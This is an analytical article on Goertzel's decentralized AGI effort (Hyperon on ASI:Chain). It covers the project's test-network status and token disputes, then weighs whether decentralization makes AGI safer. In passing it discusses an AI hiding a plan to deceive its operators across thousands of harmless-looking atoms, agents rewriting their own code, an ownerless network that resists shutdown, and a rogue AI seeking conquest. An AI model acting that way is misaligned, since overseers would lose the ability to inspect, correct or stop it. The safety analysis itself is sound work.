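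Logical reasoning may allow some of the checking to be recovered. Finding a chain of inference might take a million lookups, but the finished chain might have only twenty steps. An agent could do the search off-chain and submit the twenty steps, which other nodes could check in a small fraction of a second at Meredith's rate. The nodes could confirm that the conclusion followed from its premises, but not that the agent had considered all the relevant evidence. They would also need to see the premises, so this would work better for public knowledge than for hospital records.

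### From plan to test network

Goertzel and colleagues expected the tools to go from early tests to full production versions over 2023–25, but at the end of that period ASI:Chain was a DevNet, a network for developers to experiment on. It began as a closed beta, and the ASI Alliance opened it to the public on November 26, 2025. Developers can get free test tokens, and in *How do I participate in consensus on DevNet*, the alliance invites outsiders to run validators, the nodes that take part in consensus.

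After the DevNet, the alliance plans to launch two versions of a TestNet, which is a more complete rehearsal, and then a MainNet for real use. Some of the work has moved to later stages. The table compares the ASI Alliance roadmap from the closed beta with the one on its website in April 2026.

| Work | Stage in the closed-beta roadmap | Stage and status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress and speed tests | DevNet | TestNet V2, in progress |
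| Outside security audits | DevNet | MainNet V1, not started |
| Shard for shared memory | DevNet | TestNet V2, not started |
| Shard for renting computing power | DevNet | MainNet V1, not started |
| First Hyperon shard | Not listed | MainNet V1, not started |

By April 2026 the alliance had completed an alpha version of the compiler from MeTTa to Rholang, but the code editor in its wallet still accepted only Rholang, with MeTTa "to be added shortly".

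ASI:Chain was still a DevNet on July 31, 2026, according to *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026). The byline calls Hayes a "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI wrote the article, but Goertzel gave a consistent account in a post from around the same time, describing ASI:Chain as a blockchain "we're in the process of rolling out". As of December 2026 there is no public sign of a MainNet, or of a Hyperon system running across machines with independent owners.

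Goertzel writes in the same post that his team is "already" splitting the AtomSpace across many nodes, but is still debugging the tools, scaling them up and integrating them. No Hyperon shard had been started as of April, so he is more likely describing internal tests than a working public system.

Of the tools in the 2023 plan, Rholang is now central to ASI:Chain. Goertzel still names NuNet among the tools his team is working on, but the planned shard for renting computing power would use ASI:Cloud instead. The Defiant's *ASI:Cloud Exits Beta and Starts Delivering Enterprise-Grade AI Workloads* describes ASI:Cloud as combining computing infrastructure from CUDOS, another alliance member, with SingularityNET's AI software. The alliance's recent descriptions of the system no longer mention HyperCycle, whose role ASI:Chain seems to have taken over. The alliance does not appear to have explained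 the change.

Even a finished MainNet would be decentralized only if independent parties ran enough of it. Meredith's example of a shard in the 2023 paper has nodes in Amazon, Google and IBM data centers. Such a shard would survive the failure of any one data center, but if SingularityNET rented all the machines, it would control the whole shard. The alliance has not published how many independent owners run ASI:Chain validators or what share of the tokens backs each one, which would help show how decentralized the network is.

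### The alliance and its token

CUDOS joined the ASI Alliance in September 2024. Since Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, the members have been Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS. The alliance called Ocean's departure a natural transition and said it would not affect the core technology, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. The claim is plausible for Hyperon, since Ocean specialized in trading data and neither DAS nor Rholang came from Ocean.

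The departure had a larger effect on the shared token. The alliance had rebranded Fetch.ai's FET as "ASI" without creating a new contract, so most exchanges still list it as FET. By the time Ocean left, holders had converted about 81% of OCEAN tokens into FET. Unchained's *Ocean Protocol Accused of Dumping $120 Million in Fetch.ai Tokens* cites an analysis by the blockchain-tracing company Bubblemaps suggesting that Ocean had converted 661 million of its own tokens into about 286 million FET. Nearly 270 million of these then went to the exchange Binance or to a private trading firm. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of unauthorized transfers.

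A token open to such disputes is an awkward way to price computing, because a hospital that charges one token per search cannot know what it will earn next month, and a laboratory that pays in tokens cannot plan its budget. Goertzel told DL News that he expects early shards to use stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. In April 2026 the alliance was still working out the economics of ASI:Chain's own token.

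## Is decentralized AGI safer?

The 2023 paper made a short political argument for decentralization, which was that a good outcome is less likely if a small group controls the first powerful AGIs. By 2026, Goertzel was arguing at greater length that whether decentralization is safer depends on circumstances. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he writes that it rules out some disasters but leaves others possible.

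He uses "safety" narrowly, to mean that an AGI would not destroy, enslave or otherwise gravely harm humanity. He sets aside whether it would share human values in general.

The essay responds to two June 2026 proposals about AI systems that build their own, more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, with ways to verify that everyone has stopped. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a US federal agency that would test the most capable models before release but could not block them. It also proposes that the government protect America's lead in computing power and invest in defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

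Goertzel objects that a pause depends on giant data centers that inspectors can find, and that anyone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards. The second objection is fair for safeguards built into a model, but OpenAI's plan for defense relies mostly on measures such as biodefense and cybersecurity, which nobody can remove by retraining a model.

In Goertzel's view, whether open or closed development is safer depends on seven conditions, which he calls "hinges":

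1. Chokepoint: whether AGI needs giant data centers that governments could monitor.
2. Observability: whether people can tell what the system is doing.
3. Takeoff: whether self-improvement is gradual or sudden.
4. Forkability: whether someone can take a copy and run it alone for their own ends.
5. Lead-scaling: whether a large network keeps pulling ahead of breakaway copies.
6. Offense–defense: whether an early advantage in AI helps attackers more than defenders.
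7. Stewardship: whether the people in charge want what is good for humanity and are competent enough to achieve it.

He argues that Hyperon on ASI:Chain would improve the odds on each. ASI:Chain is still a test network, so his argument is about a design rather than a working system.

### Ordinary hardware and the option to pause

Goertzel expects AGI to run on large networks of ordinary computers, partly because of predictive coding, an alternative to the backpropagation used to train today's LLMs. Backpropagation sends each error back through the whole neural network. In predictive coding, each part of the network learns mainly from its neighbors, so distant machines should have less to exchange. If this works for AGI, inspectors would have no giant installation to watch, and nobody could enforce a pause.

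Anthropic concedes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and its later disclosures make the problem look worse. In December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which discusses how AI companies could limit their pace. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms.

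Suppose a good home graphics card sustains 40 trillion operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 79,000 of these cards a year, ignoring time lost moving data between them. But Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the decline at 16- to 60-fold. After two years, reaching the same capability in a year would take about 2,200 cards at Epoch AI's rate, or about 310 at the low end of MIRI's range.

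In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN called Anthropic's figures really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic still supports thresholds, but lower ones. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that since June the company has recommended regulating large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

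Goertzel is probably right that a pause would be hard to enforce for long, but that doesn't mean a network of home computers could reach AGI first. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this is a reason to restrict computing for research. Even if it takes a giant data center to discover a training method, copying it may take much less computing, so restrictions could delay the first AGI without preventing later copies.

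Goertzel's agents also depend on the big laboratories for now. In a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said that OmegaClaw, which adds Hyperon's memory and reasoning to an ordinary LLM, was "piggybacking on LLMs". He also said his projects needed much more computing power.

A deeper objection is that if Hyperon did produce AGI on ordinary hardware, it would itself remove the chokepoint, and publishing the code would take away an option that governments might have wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, but that open code and science could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrived. The leader might then be unable to adopt any safety measure that caused a delay without losing its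 lead.

Goertzel told Shapira that he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, because he thinks his own group will get to AGI first, a reason that will not reassure anyone who doubts that forecast.

### Reading the system's reasoning

Hyperon's knowledge is more explicit than an LLM's. PLN can show the steps behind a conclusion, people can query the AtomSpace, and the programs that Hyperon evolves are ordinary code. Goertzel says people have to infer an LLM's goals from its behavior. He also thinks a public network would be easier to inspect than a closed corporate laboratory.

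He has a point about the laboratories. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic plans to give several outside organizations much the same access as its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The public would still depend on what those evaluators were free to publish.

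But inspectors who can read every atom may still not understand what the system is doing. Someone who read one atom per second, day and night, would need nine and a half years to get through the 300 million atoms in the largest DAS test. Inspectors who know what to look for could use queries instead, and could easily find every atom linked to "smallpox". It would be much harder to find a plan to deceive the system's operators if the plan were spread over thousands of atoms with machine-generated names, each harmless on its own.

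A person can check a chain of twenty inference steps and see why the conclusion follows from the premises, but the chain doesn't show why the system pursued that conclusion instead of a million others. That choice depends on patterns the system has learned from its past reasoning, and those patterns could be as hard to interpret as a neural network's weights.

MeTTa cannot inspect the inside of a neural network, so a log might record that an LLM suggested a step but not why. Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw agents sometimes misunderstand their users and "go off and do the wrong dumb thing". Agents also occasionally disable themselves by rewriting their own code, so the team has them try changes on a clone first. Goertzel considers these agents too weak to be dangerous. Readable code did not prevent these failures, though it may have made them easier to fix.

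David Wood, a futurist who attended a SingularityNET summit in 2025, is sympathetic to the project. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) calls for advanced AI that is neither autonomous nor inscrutable, and suggests that AI on ASI:Chain might qualify. He also warns that transparency and a lack of autonomy "are not silver bullets". Hyperon itself may not qualify. Goertzel told Shapira that beneficial AGI needs an architecture that is "motivated and agentic at the core", which is close to the autonomy Wood hopes to avoid.

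### What a copy would be worth

Anyone can download an open-weight model, train away its safeguards and run it privately. Goertzel agrees that this kind of openness is dangerous. He thinks his network would be different because much of its intelligence would come from constantly updated shared knowledge and from many agents working together. Someone could copy the code, but the copy would lose access to both. As more people joined the network, it would improve faster and the copy would fall further behind.

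This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's claim about hardware. If AGI can run on ordinary computers, someone who copies it needs only ordinary computers too. Both claims could be true if an AGI's strength comes mainly from accumulated experience, which is harder to buy than machines. But Goertzel gives no measurements to support this, and LLMs are a partial counterexample, because their weights hold a great deal of general ability and anyone who obtains them can run them alone.

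A copy can also become dangerous while falling further behind the network. Suppose a single number could measure capability, and a system could cause a catastrophe once it scored 50. The network scores 100, and a copy cut off from it scores 40. Over the next year, the network's score doubles to 200 while the copy's rises by a quarter to 50. The network has gone from 2.5 times the copy's score to 4 times, but the copy can now cause a catastrophe.

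Goertzel concedes this problem. He imagines a group that uses an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network to make a biological weapon, then waits out the consequences in a bunker. The attackers need an advantage in only one field, while defenders have to defend every field. He also accepts that a state might rebuild much of the network's advantage for itself.

He replies that secrecy offers no robust protection either, because spies and reverse engineers would eventually learn how a company's AGI works. This argument is more convincing about states than about the group in the bunker, which would find it much harder to rob a guarded laboratory than to download open code.

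### Cryptographic laterality

Goertzel's proposed remedy, "cryptographic laterality", would protect the policy that decides which reasoning step Hyperon takes next. Hyperon would learn this policy by reasoning slowly at first, recording what worked, and then reusing the successful patterns. Goertzel expects the best policy to combine lessons from many fields, so a copy that had learned only from one field, such as biology, would reason less well.

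If the finished policy were stored in a file, a thief could copy it. Goertzel would instead divide it among many nodes using secret sharing, a method that splits a number into pieces so that nobody can recover it without combining enough of them.

For example, suppose the secret is 7. Choose a line that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as 7 + 4*x*, and give three nodes its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

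| Node | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 4 × 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 + 4 × 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 7 + 4 × 3 | 19 |

Any two nodes can recover the secret. Between nodes 1 and 3, the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so its value at zero is 11 − 4 = 7. Node 1's share alone gives only one point on the line, 11, which fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 4, a secret of 2 with a slope of 9, and many other combinations. Real schemes use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. They can also require more than two nodes by replacing the line with a more complicated curve.

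Nodes can calculate with a secret without recovering it. Suppose they also hold shares of a second secret, 5, which are 7, 9 and 11 on the line 5 + 2*x*. Each node adds its two shares, giving 18, 24 and 30, which lie on the line 12 + 6*x*. Any two nodes can then work out that the secrets add up to 12, although nobody has revealed either secret.

This is a simple case of secure multiparty computation. Goertzel wants the nodes to evaluate the whole policy this way and reveal only the next action, such as requesting a particular premise or refusing a task. Multiplication generally requires the nodes to exchange messages, which makes large calculations slow, so most of the reasoning would stay off-chain. Higher-stakes decisions would require more nodes. A question involving biology, chemistry and security might need a minimum number of reputable nodes from each field.

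The goal is to satisfy this condition:

Fork(*W*) < *θ* < Cap(*W*)

Cap(*W*) is the capability of the whole network, and *θ* is the level at which a detached system could help cause a catastrophe. Fork(*W*) is the capability of the best system an attacker could build from what they extracted, given a certain budget and amount of time. In the earlier example, the condition holds at first, because 40 < 50 < 100, but fails a year later. The condition might also hold against a criminal with a month but fail against a state with ten years. Nobody has a reliable way to measure *θ*, so it would be hard to know whether a copy was above or below it.

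The remedy also makes the system harder to inspect, because overseers could not read a policy that no machine ever holds in readable form. Goertzel's design includes audit records and proofs that disclose selected facts. These could show that the nodes had followed the agreed procedure, but they would reveal much less about the goals the policy had learned.

### Ways around the protection

Goertzel has written a first draft of the mathematics and says there is "a lot more to do". He also openly acknowledges what the scheme would not prevent.

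The main remaining attack is distillation, in which an attacker collects many of the network's outputs and trains another system to produce similar ones, without seeing the hidden policy. OpenAI and other American companies have accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this to their models.

To resist imitation, Goertzel would restrict what each output reveals, limit and audit queries, and make the policy depend on fast-changing information such as the nodes' current reputations. These measures should slow attackers, but query limits would also inconvenience honest customers. He also argues, against OpenAI's plan, that AI capabilities spread to everyone "within months" regardless of who leads, and if he is right, his own network would have trouble keeping its lead too.

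Secret sharing also doesn't stop authorized nodes from misusing the policy. If enough of them approve a dangerous request, the network may carry it out. Fake identities would make this easier, because an attacker who secretly runs 60 of 100 nodes could alone approve any decision that requires 60. Goertzel says the scheme therefore depends on a reliable system of identity and reputation. Even with such a system, a debugging log that recorded the policy in readable form could undo the protection.

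The protection would be weakest early on, before the network had accumulated much protected experience. Goertzel told Shapira that he most fears the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence. If Hyperon reached human level while its network was still small, copying would be easiest during that period.

### A balance among many AIs

Shapira doubts that a world with many owners of superhuman AI would settle into a stable balance, and asked whether one "island" of AI was likely to go rogue and try to conquer the others. Goertzel thought this was more likely before superintelligence than after it. Before superintelligence arrives, he would rather have many groups around the world pursuing their own aims than Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each controlling a powerful AGI. He sees no realistic prospect of a benevolent world government managing the transition. His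 comparison leaves out intermediate options, such as several competing companies under outside inspection.

After that, Goertzel expects superintelligences to form a "mindplex", something between a single mind and a society. He argues that they would cooperate because agents that share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents that hide their ideas. But when Shapira suggested that combining selfish AIs might not help much, Goertzel agreed. He was relying on the individual AIs to care about humans and other sentient beings.

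He thinks he has a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself. He has not managed to prove the same for an AGI barely at human level, or to convince himself that a malevolent AGI would become kind. A good outcome therefore depends heavily on the goals people give the first AGIs, which in turn depend on who those people are.

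### Who would be in charge

A company has to earn money for its shareholders and a state seeks power, so Goertzel expects both to put human welfare second. A decentralized network would serve a mixture of its participants' interests, which he thinks would be closer to the general good.

The effect of decentralization depends on who takes part. ASI:Chain's current consensus method gives influence to people who own tokens. Goertzel worries about who will support people in the Central African Republic as AI takes over human work, but few of them are likely to own many tokens. OpenAI would leave the main decisions to democratic governments, which give their poor citizens a vote, but an American federal framework would also leave Central Africans without one.

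Large token holders could also take control. If one investor owned 40% of the tokens and the owners of only half the remaining tokens voted, the investor would cast 40 of every 70 votes, or 57%. Goertzel calls capture by powerful participants an unsolved engineering problem. He proposes to give weight to reputation, spread participation widely and set constitutional limits on what the network may do. Reputation could offset wealth, but the earliest members would have had the longest time to build it. Constitutional limits would also need protection from a majority that wanted to repeal them.

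A network without an owner may also be difficult to stop. Goertzel counts this as a strength, because no company or government could shut the network down for its own purposes, but it would also hinder people trying to shut down an AGI that had become dangerous. Secret sharing might give node owners a limited way to intervene. If a protected decision needs 60 of 100 nodes, the owners of any 41 can block it by refusing to take part. But they would have to recognize the danger and act together in time, and any off-chain reasoning could continue without them.
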